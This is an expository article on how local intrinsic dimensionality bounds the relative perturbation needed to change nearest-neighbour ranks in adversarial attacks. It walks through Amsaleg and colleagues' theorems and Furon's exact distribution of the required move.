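# Local intrinsic dimensionality and the adversarial vulnerability of classifiers

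## The claim and the terms it uses

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the amount of data around a given point in a data set grows as one moves outward from it. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. In *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016) proved that the higher the LID at a point, the smaller the move that turns one of its more distant neighbours into its nearest neighbour. The size of the move is measured relative to the distance between the point and that neighbour. The theorem covers nearest-neighbour search with ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, in the limit of ever larger data sets. They conjectured that the same trend holds for deep neural networks and other classifiers,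 and offered an intuition for this but no proof.

### Perturbations and nearest neighbours

A classifier takes an input, stored as a list of numbers, and returns a label. To fool a neural network, an attacker typically runs an optimisation that searches for the smallest change to the input that makes the network return a label of the attacker's choice. In one example from the 2016 report, a network labels a photograph of a shark "binocular" after the attacker adds noise. Perturbations built against one network often fool others, so it is hard to attribute the vulnerability to the quirks of any single model.

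Most experiments limit the size of the change. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255 of the brightness range for each colour value (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*). A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still labels correctly under the strongest attack the experimenters tried within the limit.

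A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier stores labelled examples, finds the k closest to a new input, and returns their majority label. With k = 1, it returns the label of the closest example. A classic result is that, with unlimited data, the 1-NN classifier errs at most twice as often as the best possible classifier.

The attack on a nearest-neighbour classifier is also easy to analyse. The attacker picks a stored example with a different label and moves the input in a straight line towards it. That example becomes the input's nearest neighbour before the input reaches it, and the label changes. How hard the classifier is to fool depends on how far the attacker has to move the input.

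### From the volume of a ball to LID

Take two balls around the same centre in m-dimensional space, with radii $r_1$ and $r_2$ and volumes $V_1$ and $V_2$. Volume grows as the m-th power of the radius, so

$$\frac{V_2}{V_1} = \left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)^m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}.$$

Doubling the radius of a ball in three dimensions multiplies its volume by 8, and ln 8 / ln 2 = 3. The formula gives the dimension from the growth in volume alone. Houle (2015), in *Inlierness, Outlierness, Hubness and Discriminability*, describes how the computer scientists Karger and Ruhl applied this idea to finite data sets by counting the data points inside each ball instead of measuring its volume.

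Houle's own step was to replace counts with probability. Fix a reference point, and let F(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r of it. Set the two radii to r and (1 + ε)r, and let ε shrink to zero. The two-ball formula becomes

$$\mathrm{ID}_F(r) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{\ln\big(F((1+\varepsilon)r)/F(r)\big)}{\ln(1+\varepsilon)} = \frac{r \cdot F'(r)}{F(r)},$$

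where F′ is the derivative of F. For small changes this is the percentage by which the probability grows when the radius grows by one per cent. The LID of the reference point, written ℓ, is the limit of ID_F(r) as r goes to 0, wherever that limit exists.

Suppose the data fill a flat disc evenly and the reference point is at its centre. Then F(r) is proportional to r², and the formula gives 2r²/r² = 2 at every radius inside the disc. If the disc lies in a space with a thousand coordinates, the distances within it stay the same, and so does ℓ. Furon (2020), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, shows more generally that a Gaussian cloud spanning a flat sheet of dimension d′ through the reference point has ℓ = d′. But a point with ℓ = 7 need not lie on any seven-dimensional sheet, because ℓ depends only on distances and many arrangements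 of data share the same distances from one point. ℓ also need not be a whole number. Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation within Tight Localities*, explain that real data vary in density along a sheet and stray from it, and that LID combines both effects into one value.

Since F′(r)/F(r) is the derivative of ln F(r), ID_F(r) is the slope of ln F plotted against ln r. Close to the reference point that slope is nearly constant and equal to ℓ, and integrating it from r to w gives the local power law:

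$$\frac{F(r)}{F(w)} \approx \left(\frac{r}{w}\right)^{\ell}.$$

Houle proved an exact form of the power law that includes a correction factor. This factor tends to 1 as both radii shrink to zero while their ratio stays within fixed bounds, so the power law alone is a good approximation close to a point. In a small data set, even the hundredth nearest neighbour may be too far away for the power law to be accurate.

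Increasing the radius of a small ball by 1% multiplies its volume by 1.01² ≈ 1.02 in two dimensions and by 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64 in fifty. If the ball held 1,000 data points, it would gain about 20 in two dimensions and about 640 in fifty. Those 640 points lie in a thin shell just outside the original ball, at almost the same distance from the centre as the points just inside it, so moving the centre slightly is enough to change their order by distance.

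### Estimating LID from a sample

Nobody knows F for a real data set, so ℓ has to come from the distances that one can measure. Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be the distances from the reference point to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order. The standard estimate, which statisticians call the Hill estimator, is

$$\hat{\ell} = \frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}.$$

Neighbours at distances 8, 9, 9.5 and 10 give an LID estimate of about 10.5, while neighbours at 2, 5, 8 and 10 give about 1.6, because the estimate is higher when the distances are bunched together. Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues derived the formula in *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2015) as the maximum-likelihood estimate under the power law. They also showed that its standard error is about ℓ/√k, so an estimate of 50 from 100 neighbours has a standard error of about 5.

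In one set of simulations, the estimates settled at around 100 neighbours. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) explains that using more neighbours reduces noise but brings in structure from farther away, which can push the estimate up or down. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) tested the maximum-likelihood estimator on 5,000 points spread evenly through balls of known dimension. The estimates were too low, and the shortfall grew with the true dimension. This is a problem for the theory of adversarial vulnerability, because its interesting cases are the ones with high LID.

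An LID figure means little without its estimator and neighbourhood size, because estimates vary widely with both. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits stored as 784 grey values each, Amsaleg and colleagues obtained a mean LID of 6.3 in 2015, using 1,000 neighbours per point. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, report 13.4 from a maximum-likelihood estimate with 5 neighbours. The same method gives 27.7 for CIFAR-10, which therefore looks higher-dimensional than MNIST. In the same comparison, local principal component analysis, which counts the directions in which nearby points vary, reverses the order, with 38 for MNIST and 9 for CIFAR-10. All of these values are far below the number of pixels, and that finding is safe to rely on.

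### Rank and relative perturbation

The query is the point whose neighbours a system looks up. The target is the data point that the attacker wants to move up or down in the query's list of neighbours. Its original rank $k_x$ is its place in that list before the attack, and the target rank $k_t$ is the place the attacker wants it to have. Furon lets the attacker move the target from its position x to a new position y, with the query at q, and measures the cost as the relative perturbation

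$$\delta = \frac{\lVert x - y \rVert}{\lVert x - q \rVert}.$$

Suppose the target, now at rank $k_x$, moves straight towards the query. It reaches rank $k_t$ once it is as close as the neighbour that now holds that rank. If $r_k$ is the distance from the query to its k-th neighbour, the target must cover a fraction δ = 1 − $r_{k_t}/r_{k_x}$ of its distance to the query. About k/n of a data set of n points lies within distance $r_k$, so by the power law the ratio $r_{k_t}/r_{k_x}$ is roughly $(k_t/k_x)^{1/\ell}$. To bring the hundredth neighbour into first place, the attacker must cover about 90% of the distance when ℓ = 2, and about 9% when ℓ = 50. In its roughest form, the claim is that the required move shrinks in this way as ℓ grows. The geometry is harder if the attacker moves the query instead, because every distance in the list then changes at once.

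δ is a fraction of a distance, and it carries no information about length until one knows the distance. Furon gives the reason for working with the fraction: as a data set grows, the neighbours of any query crowd in on it, so the absolute perturbation shrinks to zero whatever the dimension. The fraction does not, and its limiting behaviour depends on ℓ.

With this choice, a small δ can be a long move. Salvatore and colleagues note that two random points in a unit cube with 3,072 coordinates, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, have an expected squared distance of 512. They lie about 22.6 apart, so a δ of 0.1 between them is a move of length 2.3. A perturbation within the 8/255 limit has a length of at most 1.74. Real images are not random points, and near neighbours lie closer together, so the comparison only indicates the scale. Still, a theorem about small δ does not necessarily apply to changes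 that people fail to notice.

### Four quantities called "dimension"

Papers on adversarial examples use the word "dimension" for at least four quantities, and for the same images the numbers differ a hundredfold.

| Quantity | What it describes | Value for CIFAR-10 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| LID (ℓ) | the data around one point | about 28 (maximum likelihood, 5 neighbours) |
| Ambient dimension (d) | the space that holds the data | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 |
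| Dimension gap | ambient dimension minus the dimension of the data | about 3,044 |
| Effective dimension of a class region | the inputs that one trained network assigns to one class | about 3,060 for a standard network |

Ambient dimension can change while LID stays the same. Replacing every pixel of every image with a b × b block of identical pixels multiplies the ambient dimension by b² and all distances by b, but it leaves ℓ unchanged, since ℓ depends only on ratios of distances. A theorem about LID therefore predicts no change in δ. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that attacks on trained networks get easier as the resolution of the same pictures rises, which is evidence about ambient dimension. Genuine high-resolution photographs also contain detail that small ones lack, so their LID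 may differ too, but the pixel count isn't enough to tell.

Haldar and colleagues focus on the dimension gap. They prove for a class of two-layer networks that, when the gap is wider, smaller perturbations away from the surface near which the data lie are enough to change the classification. Their argument and the one from LID can lead to opposite conclusions. If the ambient dimension is fixed, data of higher intrinsic dimension have a narrower gap, so these perturbations should need to be larger, whereas the LID theorem implies that a smaller perturbation is enough to change a point's neighbours.

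Salvatore and colleagues measure a property of the network, the effective dimension of a class region, meaning the set of inputs to which the network gives more than 90% probability of one class. They sample this region by adjusting random noise until the network is confident, then compute how many directions the samples effectively spread over. The result for a standard CIFAR-10 network, about 3,060, is close to the dimension gap, but the similarity is misleading. The gap is large because natural images occupy very few of the available directions, whereas the class region has a high dimension because the network gives the class high probability for inputs that vary in almost all of them.

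LID also depends on the space in which one measures it. A layer of a neural network turns each input into a vector of activations. The space of these vectors, called the feature space, has its own distances and therefore its own LID. Furon's LID estimates are often above 30 for CIFAR images in a 2,048-dimensional feature space, and often below 5 for two collections of web-search vectors with 100 coordinates.

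### The main works

The theorem first appeared in June 2016 as a technical report of the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2017) presented it under the same title at an IEEE workshop in Rennes in December 2017. The journal version, *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020), deals with the ranking of search results as the query moves towards or away from a target. Some catalogues date it to 2021. Furon's alternative proof dates from October 2020 and was revised in May 2022.

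## The original proof: moving a query towards a distant neighbour

An attacker who alters an image before submitting it to a classifier moves the query and leaves the stored data unchanged. Amsaleg and colleagues analysed this attack in their 2016 report. Moving the query changes its distance to every stored point, so the target's final rank depends on how much data lies around the query's new position. The LID at the original position does not directly give this amount, so the proof bounds it using the data there and around the target.

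From here on, x is the query, z is the target, and y is the point the attacker moves the query to. (In the definition of δ taken from Furon, x was the target.) $F_X$, $F_Y$ and $F_Z$ are the distance distributions around x, y and z.

### Neighbours "by expectation"

Which point is a query's hundredth neighbour, and how far away it is, depends on which points happened to enter the data set. The theorem avoids this by describing the distribution that generates the data. Suppose someone draws n points from it. A location z is a k-nearest neighbour of x by expectation if, on average, k of the n points fall within the distance ρ between x and z. In terms of the distance distribution, this means

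$$F_X(\rho) = \frac{k}{n}.$$

With n = 1,000,000 and k = 1,000, ρ is the radius of the ball around x that holds 0.1% of the probability. That ball might contain 970 points in one sample and 1,030 in another. The target z can be any location on the ball's surface, even if no data point is there.

The attacker likewise aims to make the target z a 1-nearest neighbour of the new position y by expectation, which means that $F_Y(\lVert y - z\rVert) \le 1/n$. On average, at most one of the n points lies closer to y than z does. This is weaker than making z the actual nearest neighbour in a given data set. If the average is exactly one and n is large, no point lies closer in about 37% of samples, because $(1-1/n)^n$ tends to 1/e.

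### The lemma: one ball inside two others

The geometry is in a lemma that does not mention LID. Let the query and the target be a distance v apart, with $F_X(v) = q$. The attacker wants a position y from which the ball that just reaches z holds at most some smaller probability p. The construction uses three more lengths:

- u is the smallest radius at which a ball around x holds probability p/2.
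- w is the smallest radius at which a ball around z holds probability p/2.
- δv is the distance from x to y, measured along the straight segment from x to z, with δ between 0 and 1/2.

The lemma states that

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{v^2-u^2}{v^2-u^2+w^2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F_Y(\lVert y-z\rVert) \le p.$$

The proof needs no information about the data around y. It fits a ball around y inside the two balls around x and z, whose probabilities add up to p.

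The first step is to show that the surfaces of those two balls meet. If the balls did not overlap, then u + w ≤ v, so v² ≥ u² + w². The fraction in the lemma would then be at least 1/2, and no δ below 1/2 could satisfy the condition. Neither ball contains the other. The ball around x does not contain the ball around z, because v is larger than u and so z lies outside it. The ball around x cannot sit strictly inside the ball around z, because then a smaller ball around z would already hold probability p/2, and w is the smallest radius that does. So some point h lies on both surfaces, at distance u from x and w from z.

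Now let t be the distance from y to h, and draw the ball of radius t around y. This ball lies entirely inside the union of the other two. Amsaleg and colleagues assert this without a calculation, but a line of algebra confirms it. Because y divides the segment from x to z in the proportion δ, every location a satisfies

$$\lVert a-y\rVert^2 - t^2 = (1-\delta)\big(\lVert a-x\rVert^2-u^2\big) + \delta\big(\lVert a-z\rVert^2-w^2\big).$$

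If a lies in the ball around y, the left side is zero or negative. Then at least one bracket on the right is also zero or negative, so a lies in the ball around x or the ball around z. The ball around y therefore holds probability at most p/2 + p/2 = p.

It remains to check that this ball is large enough to reach the target, which is (1 − δ)v away from y. Setting a = x in the identity gives the size of the ball:

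$$t^2 = (1-\delta)u^2 + \delta w^2 - \delta(1-\delta)v^2.$$

The ball reaches the target when t² ≥ (1 − δ)²v². Substituting t² and cancelling terms gives δw² ≥ (1 − δ)(v² − u²), which is the lemma's condition rearranged.

Suppose the target is 10 units away and both of the smaller balls have radius 8. The threshold is (100 − 64)/(100 − 64 + 64) = 0.36, so the attacker moves the query 3.6 units. The target is then 6.4 units from y. The formula for t² gives 40.96, so the ball around y has radius 6.4 and just touches the target. If the smaller balls had radius 9.5, the threshold would be under 0.1. High LID lowers the threshold because it bunches the distances together, which makes u and w almost as large as v.

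### From the balls to LID

To connect the lemma to neighbours, Amsaleg and colleagues set p = 1/n and q = k/n. The small ball around x then holds probability 1/(2n) and the large one k/n, so the ratio of the two is 1/(2k). By the local power law,

$$\frac{u}{v} \approx (2k)^{-1/\ell}.$$

If the data around z behave like the data around x, then w/v tends to the same value. Dividing the top and bottom of the lemma's fraction by v² gives the limit

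$$\frac{1-u^2/v^2}{1-u^2/v^2+w^2/v^2} \;\longrightarrow\; 1-(2k)^{-2/\ell}.$$

The full theorem includes a margin ε for the error at finite n. For every ε > 0 there is a sample size $n_0$ such that, for all n ≥ $n_0$ and any δ below 1/2,

$$\delta \ge 1-(2k)^{-2/\ell}+\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F_{Y}(\lVert y-z\rVert)\le \frac1n.$$

The sample size n does not appear in the threshold because the power law depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. The 2 multiplying k comes from splitting p into two halves, and the 2 in the exponent comes from the squared distances in the lemma.

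For k = 1,000 and ℓ = 100, $2000^{-0.02}$ is about 0.859, so δ is about 0.14. In expectation, moving the query 14% of the way to its thousandth neighbour is enough to make that neighbour the nearest. When ℓ is large, δ is roughly 2 ln(2k)/ℓ, so doubling ℓ roughly halves the required move, while doubling k from 1,000 to 2,000 lengthens it by about 9%.

This threshold is far from tight. If the data are equally dense around x and y, then $F_Y$ and $F_X$ agree, and the power law gives k(1 − δ)^ℓ as the expected number of points closer to y than z is. At the theorem's threshold that number is 1/(4k), or 1/4,000 for k = 1,000, whereas the theorem guarantees only that it is at most one. The threshold is loose because the lemma counts all the data in the two outer balls, although in high dimension the ball around y fills only a tiny part of them. Counting this way lets the proof avoid any assumption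 about the density at y.

### What the theorem assumes

The lemma's identity relies on squared Euclidean distances, and δ is a ratio of Euclidean lengths. Experiments on images usually cap the change in each colour value instead, and the theorem does not carry over to that way of measuring change without further work.

Amsaleg and colleagues assume that LID is continuous at x. They mean that every location within some distance of x must have an LID and a distance distribution that is positive and differentiable just above zero. As a location approaches x, its distance distribution must converge to $F_X$ and its LID to ℓ.

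Read literally, these conditions exclude the data that people most want to apply the theorem to. Suppose photographs occupy a thin sheet inside the space of all possible pixel values. A location slightly off the sheet has no data within a small enough distance, so its distance distribution is zero at those distances and the positivity condition fails. However, it is enough for the conditions to hold on the sheet itself. If the sheet is flat, it is a Euclidean space containing x, y and z. If it is curved, the lemma still uses only the probabilities around x and z, and both can lie on the sheet.

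The limit argument has a second, smaller gap. The proof treats $nF_Z(v)$, the query's expected rank as seen from the target, as if it tended to k, which the four conditions don't guarantee. Suppose a plane passes through x and the data are twice as dense on one side of it as on the other. LID is the same everywhere and all four conditions hold. But a target straight out from x on the dense side has a third more data within distance v than x has, however large n becomes, so the limit is 4k/3. The error hardly matters, because only its (2/ℓ)-th power enters the formula. For k = 1,000 and ℓ = 100, the threshold rises from 0.141 to 0.142. The proof actually needs the power law to hold around the target at distances up to v, which is true for data with a smoothly varying density.

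The theorem keeps the target's rank k fixed while n tends to infinity, so the target gets ever closer to the query. The theorem does not cover a target at a fixed distance, because its rank grows in proportion to n.

The theorem also gives no value for $n_0$, which may be enormous when LID is high. If the data evenly fill a 100-dimensional ball with the query at the centre, the thousandth neighbour among a billion points is 87% of the way to the edge, since $(10^{-6})^{1/100} \approx 0.87$. Bringing it within a tenth of the radius would take $10^{103}$ points. The distance does not matter in an evenly filled ball, because the power law is exact at every radius. In real data, however, the density changes between the centre and the edge, so the thousandth neighbour may lie well outside the region where the power law is accurate. Amsaleg and colleagues acknowledge that the required $n$ increases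 with LID. They also warn that the theorem describes a tendency as samples grow, and that the perturbation may not exist for a given test point in a given data set.

**δ below 1/2.** The formula can return values above 1/2, and there the theorem does not apply. Requiring $1-(2k)^{-2/\ell} < 1/2$ and solving for ℓ gives

$$\ell > 2\log_2(2k).$$

This cut-off is about 15 for k = 100 and about 22 for k = 1,000 (arithmetic from the formula; the 2016 report gives no such cut-off). The pixel-space LID estimates from 5 neighbours are 13.4 for MNIST, below the cut-off for k = 100, and 27.7 for CIFAR-10, above it. For CIFAR-10 the theorem applies and gives δ ≈ 0.32, nearly a third of the way to the hundredth neighbour.

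The restriction is stricter than the geometry requires. The proof uses δ < 1/2 only to show that the balls around x and z overlap. In the limit they overlap whenever ℓ exceeds log₂(2k), which is about 7.6 for k = 100 and 11 for k = 1,000. The proof therefore also covers these lower values of ℓ, with thresholds of up to 3/4.

The theorem also gives only a sufficient condition. It shows that a move of a certain size is enough, and that this size shrinks as LID rises, but it does not rule out that a smaller move would work. Amsaleg and colleagues claim in their title that vulnerability "increases" with intrinsic dimensionality. Strictly, that also requires a lower bound on the size of the move, and this bound must grow as LID falls. Moving the query straight towards the target may not be the smallest move that works, since the attacker could also steer the query away from competing points.

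### The journal version and its four cases

The later journal paper by Amsaleg and colleagues drops the classifier and studies retrieval, in which a system returns the k stored items most similar to a query. The attacker still moves the query, either closer to the target or farther from it. The paper measures the effect in two ways. The "query-centric" rank is the target's place in the query's neighbour list, and the "target-centric" rank is the query's place in the target's list. Together these make four cases:

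| Query moves | Rank in the query's list | Rank in the target's list |
|---|---|---|
| Closer | a search with the altered picture returns the target | a search with the target returns the altered picture |
| Farther | a search with the altered picture no longer returns the target | a search with the target no longer returns the altered picture |

Furon's *SAIDA*, a 2021 set of slides on a French research programme about secure AI for defence, describes an attack of the closer, query-centric kind. Tolias, Radenović and Chum altered an unrelated picture, such as a flower, until an image search returned the results for a different picture that the user wanted to keep private. In target-centric attacks, the altered picture is in the collection being searched. A spammer might want it to come up when other people search, and someone who has copied a photograph might want it to stay hidden when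 the owner looks for copies.

The two ranks differ because being a near neighbour is not mutual. Suppose five points lie on a line at 0, 10, 11, 12 and 13. The nearest neighbour of the point at 0 is the point at 10, but the point at 0 is only the fourth-nearest neighbour of the point at 10, after those at 11, 12 and 13. An isolated query can therefore have a target as its nearest neighbour and still be far down the target's own list of neighbours.

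The target-centric cases are also much easier to analyse. The target stays where it is, and so does every other stored point, so the only distance in the target's list that changes is the query's. Bringing the query closer is therefore the earlier problem of moving a stored point towards a fixed query, with the two roles exchanged, and the power law around the target gives the same formula:

$$\delta = 1-\left(\frac{k_t}{k_x}\right)^{1/\ell}.$$

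No smaller move achieves the same rank, because the query has to travel that distance whichever direction it moves. In this case the formula is necessary and sufficient in expectation, which the 2016 theorem did not establish. It also holds at any LID, without requiring δ to be below 1/2.

If the query moves farther away, its distance grows to (1 + δ)v, and the required δ is $(k_t/k_x)^{1/\ell} - 1$, with $k_t$ now larger than $k_x$. At ℓ = 100, moving from rank 1,000 to rank 10 takes δ ≈ 0.045, and moving from rank 10 to rank 1,000 takes δ ≈ 0.047. The two values differ much more at low LID. At ℓ = 2, the query has to move 90% of the original distance to get closer and nine times the original distance to get farther away.

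In the query-centric cases the ranks depend on $F_Y$, the distribution around the moved query. Furon's slides reproduce draft figures whose captions give the rank as $F_Y$ for the two query-centric cases and as $F_Z$ for the two target-centric ones. If the data are about as dense around y as around x, then $F_Y$ is close to $F_X$ and the calculation for the target-centric case applies unchanged.

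The query-centric formula uses the LID at the query and the target-centric formula uses the LID at the target. According to Furon (2020), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of k-NN classifiers*, the first version of the alternative proof, the journal paper's main result is the single threshold

$$1-\left(\frac{k_t}{k_x}\right)^{1/\ell},$$

to which its theorem adds a small margin ε, as in 2016. One value of ℓ is enough because, as n grows, the query and a target of fixed rank move together, and Amsaleg and colleagues argue that their LIDs become equal in the limit. For large ℓ the threshold is close to ln($k_x/k_t$)/ℓ.

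For the original task of bringing the k-th neighbour into first place, the journal threshold is less than half the 2016 one at high LID:

| ℓ | k = 100, 2016 theorem | k = 100, journal threshold | k = 1,000, 2016 theorem | k = 1,000, journal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | not covered | 0.37 | not covered | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.21 | not covered | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
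| 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The values are calculated from the two formulas, without the margin ε. "Not covered" marks cases where the 2016 formula gives 1/2 or more. Both thresholds fall roughly as 1/ℓ, so the journal paper strengthens the earlier result without changing the trend.

Neither paper's theorem involves labels. In pages from a later version of Furon's paper, reprinted in *Research activities in Integrity* (Audigier, Bas and colleagues, 2026), Furon calls the journal article the only earlier work known to the author on the robustness of nearest-neighbour retrieval apart from any supervised task. Furon keeps the journal paper's assumptions but replaces the single threshold with a probability distribution, because the distances to the $k_t$-th and $k_x$-th neighbours vary from one sample to the next.

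## The exact distribution of the perturbation needed

Furon, who also co-wrote the journal paper with seven others, worked out in the alternative proof how the perturbation an attacker needs varies from one sample to the next.

As in the definition of δ, the query stays fixed and the attacker moves the target straight towards it, from rank $k_x$ to rank $k_t$. Let X be the target's distance from the query, and T the distance of the neighbour that now holds rank $k_t$. (X is a distance here, whereas x in the lemma was the query.) The relative perturbation needed is

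$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{T}{X}.$$

If the hundredth neighbour is 10 units away and the nearest is 6 units away, bringing the hundredth into first place takes Δ = 0.4. In another sample from the same distribution, the nearest neighbour might be 7 units away, and then Δ = 0.3.

Δ is the smallest perturbation of the feature vector that makes the attack succeed. Furon does not address whether an attacker can make an image with the required feature vector.

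### What Furon assumes

Furon assumes that the distances from the query to the stored points are independent and follow the same distribution function F. This assumption puts no condition on the shape of the data. It holds if the stored points are independent draws from one distribution, but fails if, for example, the collection contains long runs of frames from the same video.

Furon also assumes that F behaves like a power of the distance near zero. For every δ between 0 and 1,

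$$\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{F((1-\delta)r)}{F(r)} = (1-\delta)^{\ell}.$$

Mathematicians call such a function regularly varying. This is the local power law again, and the exponent ℓ is the LID at the query.

Furon justifies the second assumption with extreme value theory, which studies the largest and smallest values in a sample. Distances cannot be negative, so as the sample grows, the nearest neighbours come from the part of F next to zero, which "ought to be" regularly varying. This is usually reasonable but not guaranteed. If F(r) is $e^{-1/r}$ near zero, the ratio above tends to 0 for every δ, as if ℓ were infinite. If the query lies slightly off the sheet that holds the data, no stored point can be closer than that gap, so F is zero over a short range. In both cases T and X become nearly equal as the sample grows and Δ tends to zero, which makes the attacker's task easier in the limit.

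### Deriving the distribution

Statisticians call the values of a sorted random sample its order statistics. T and X are two of them, and their joint density has a standard form. Leaving out a constant, it is

$$F(t)^{k_t-1}\, f(t)\, \big[F(x)-F(t)\big]^{k_x-k_t-1} f(x)\, \big[1-F(x)\big]^{n-k_x},$$

where f is the derivative of F and t and x are possible values of T and X. From left to right, the factors stand for $k_t - 1$ points closer than t, one point at t, $k_x - k_t - 1$ points between t and x, one point at x, and the remaining $n - k_x$ points farther out.

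Now replace the two distances with two probabilities. Let ξ = F(X) be the probability within distance X of the query, and let B = F(T)/F(X) be the share of that probability that lies within distance T. In these variables the density becomes

$$B^{k_t-1}(1-B)^{k_x-k_t-1}\;\cdot\;\xi^{k_x-1}(1-\xi)^{n-k_x}.$$

One factor contains only B and the other only ξ, so B and ξ are independent. The factor with B is the density of a Beta distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1, with parameters $k_t$ and $k_x - k_t$. This step is exact for every sample size. F no longer appears, so B has the same distribution whatever the data look like.

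The case $k_t = 1$, $k_x = 100$ shows where the distribution comes from. Ninety-nine points are closer to the query than its hundredth neighbour. For each of them, take the fraction of the probability within X that lies closer to the query than that point does. These 99 fractions are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. B is the smallest of them, and its mean is 1/100.

LID enters only when one converts probabilities back to distances. The average of ξ is $k_x/(n+1)$, so ξ shrinks to zero as n grows and the power law becomes accurate at both distances. Then B is approximately $(T/X)^\ell$, which gives Furon's result: as n grows, the distribution of Δ converges to that of

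$$\Delta = 1 - B^{1/\ell}, \qquad B \sim \mathrm{Beta}(k_t,\; k_x-k_t).$$

Furon derives this limit in a slightly longer way, by writing the probability that Δ is below a given δ as an integral over ξ and applying Laplace's method. This method approximates an integral by the part that dominates as n grows, which here is the part near ξ = 0. If the power law holds exactly out to the $k_x$-th neighbour, as it does for a query at the centre of an evenly filled ball, the formula for Δ is exact at any sample size.

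### Typical values and their spread

For $k_t = 1$, the probability that a move of size δ is enough has a simple form:

$$P(\Delta \le \delta) = \big(1-(1-\delta)^{\ell}\big)^{k_x-1}.$$

After the move, each of the $k_x - 1$ points that were closer than the target is still closer with probability $(1-\delta)^\ell$, and the attack succeeds only if none of them is. Setting the formula to one half gives the median,

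$$1-\big(1-2^{-1/(k_x-1)}\big)^{1/\ell}.$$

For $k_t$ of 2 or more, and $k_x$ at least two higher, Furon gives the approximation

$$1-\left(\frac{3k_t-1}{3k_x-2}\right)^{1/\ell}.$$

The mode, the value at which the density is highest, is

$$1-\left(\frac{k_t\ell-1}{(k_x-1)\ell-1}\right)^{1/\ell},$$

provided that $k_t\ell > 1$ and $k_x - k_t > 1$. Furon reports finding no closed form for the mean except when $k_t = 1$, and approximates it with a Taylor series. In fact, the standard formula for the moments of a Beta distribution covers every case:

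$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = 1-\frac{\Gamma(k_t+1/\ell)\,\Gamma(k_x)}{\Gamma(k_t)\,\Gamma(k_x+1/\ell)},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

All of these are close to the journal threshold, $1-(k_t/k_x)^{1/\ell}$, because $k_t/k_x$ is the mean of B. For large ℓ, Furon simplifies the mean further to ln($k_x/k_t$)/ℓ.

The table gives the values for bringing the hundredth neighbour into first place.

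| $k_x$ = 100, $k_t$ = 1 | ℓ = 10 | ℓ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Journal threshold | 0.369 | 0.088 |
| Mode | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| Median | 0.391 | 0.095 |
| Mean | 0.399 | 0.098 |
| Approximation ln(100)/ℓ | 0.461 | 0.092 |
| Standard deviation | 0.072 | 0.023 |
| Enough in 5% of cases | 0.296 | 0.068 |
| Enough in 95% of cases | 0.531 | 0.140 |
| Success rate at the journal threshold | 37% | 37% |

The logarithmic approximation is poor at ℓ = 10 and looks better at ℓ = 50, but for a first-place target it does not become exact however large ℓ gets. As ℓ grows, the mean approaches 5.18/ℓ, while the approximation gives 4.61/ℓ. The Taylor series behind the approximation works well when B stays close to its average, but when $k_t = 1$ the standard deviation of B is about as large as its mean.

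The standard deviation of Δ falls from 0.072 to 0.023 as ℓ rises from 10 to 50. B does not depend on ℓ, which only determines which root of B to take. In 90% of cases B lies between about 0.0005 and 0.03. The tenth roots of these numbers are 0.47 and 0.70, and the fiftieth roots are 0.86 and 0.93. Higher roots bring all the values closer to 1, so Δ lies in a narrow band just above zero.

Furon describes this as Δ concentrating around its expectation. The absolute spread does shrink, but the mean shrinks just as fast. The standard deviation is 18% of the mean at ℓ = 10 and 23% at ℓ = 50. When ℓ = 50, an attacker who is unlucky in where the neighbours lie may still need to move the point twice as far as a lucky one. The relative spread is smaller if the attacker accepts a lower place. Moving the hundredth neighbour into tenth place at ℓ = 50 requires a mean Δ of about 0.046, with a standard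 deviation of about 0.006, or 13% of the mean.

The distribution also gives a lower limit on the size of the move, which the 2016 theorem did not. At ℓ = 10, 95% of cases need a Δ above 0.296, while at ℓ = 50, 95% need one below 0.140. Raising ℓ lowers every percentile of Δ, so "vulnerability increases with LID" is true for a change of rank under Furon's assumptions. Furon also compared the predicted distribution with distances from six collections of feature vectors.

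### Moving away, and moving the query

The same argument covers an attacker who wants to push a target down the list. Now $k_t$ is larger than $k_x$, the target has to retreat to distance T, and Δ = T/X − 1. In the limit,

$$\Delta = B^{-1/\ell}-1, \qquad B\sim \mathrm{Beta}(k_x,\;k_t-k_x).$$

The median move needed to make the nearest neighbour the hundredth nearest is 0.64 times the neighbour's original distance at ℓ = 10, and 0.10 times at ℓ = 50.

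When the query moves and the target stays fixed, Furon applies the result to distances measured from the target and evaluates ℓ at the target. This is the target-centric case of Amsaleg and colleagues.

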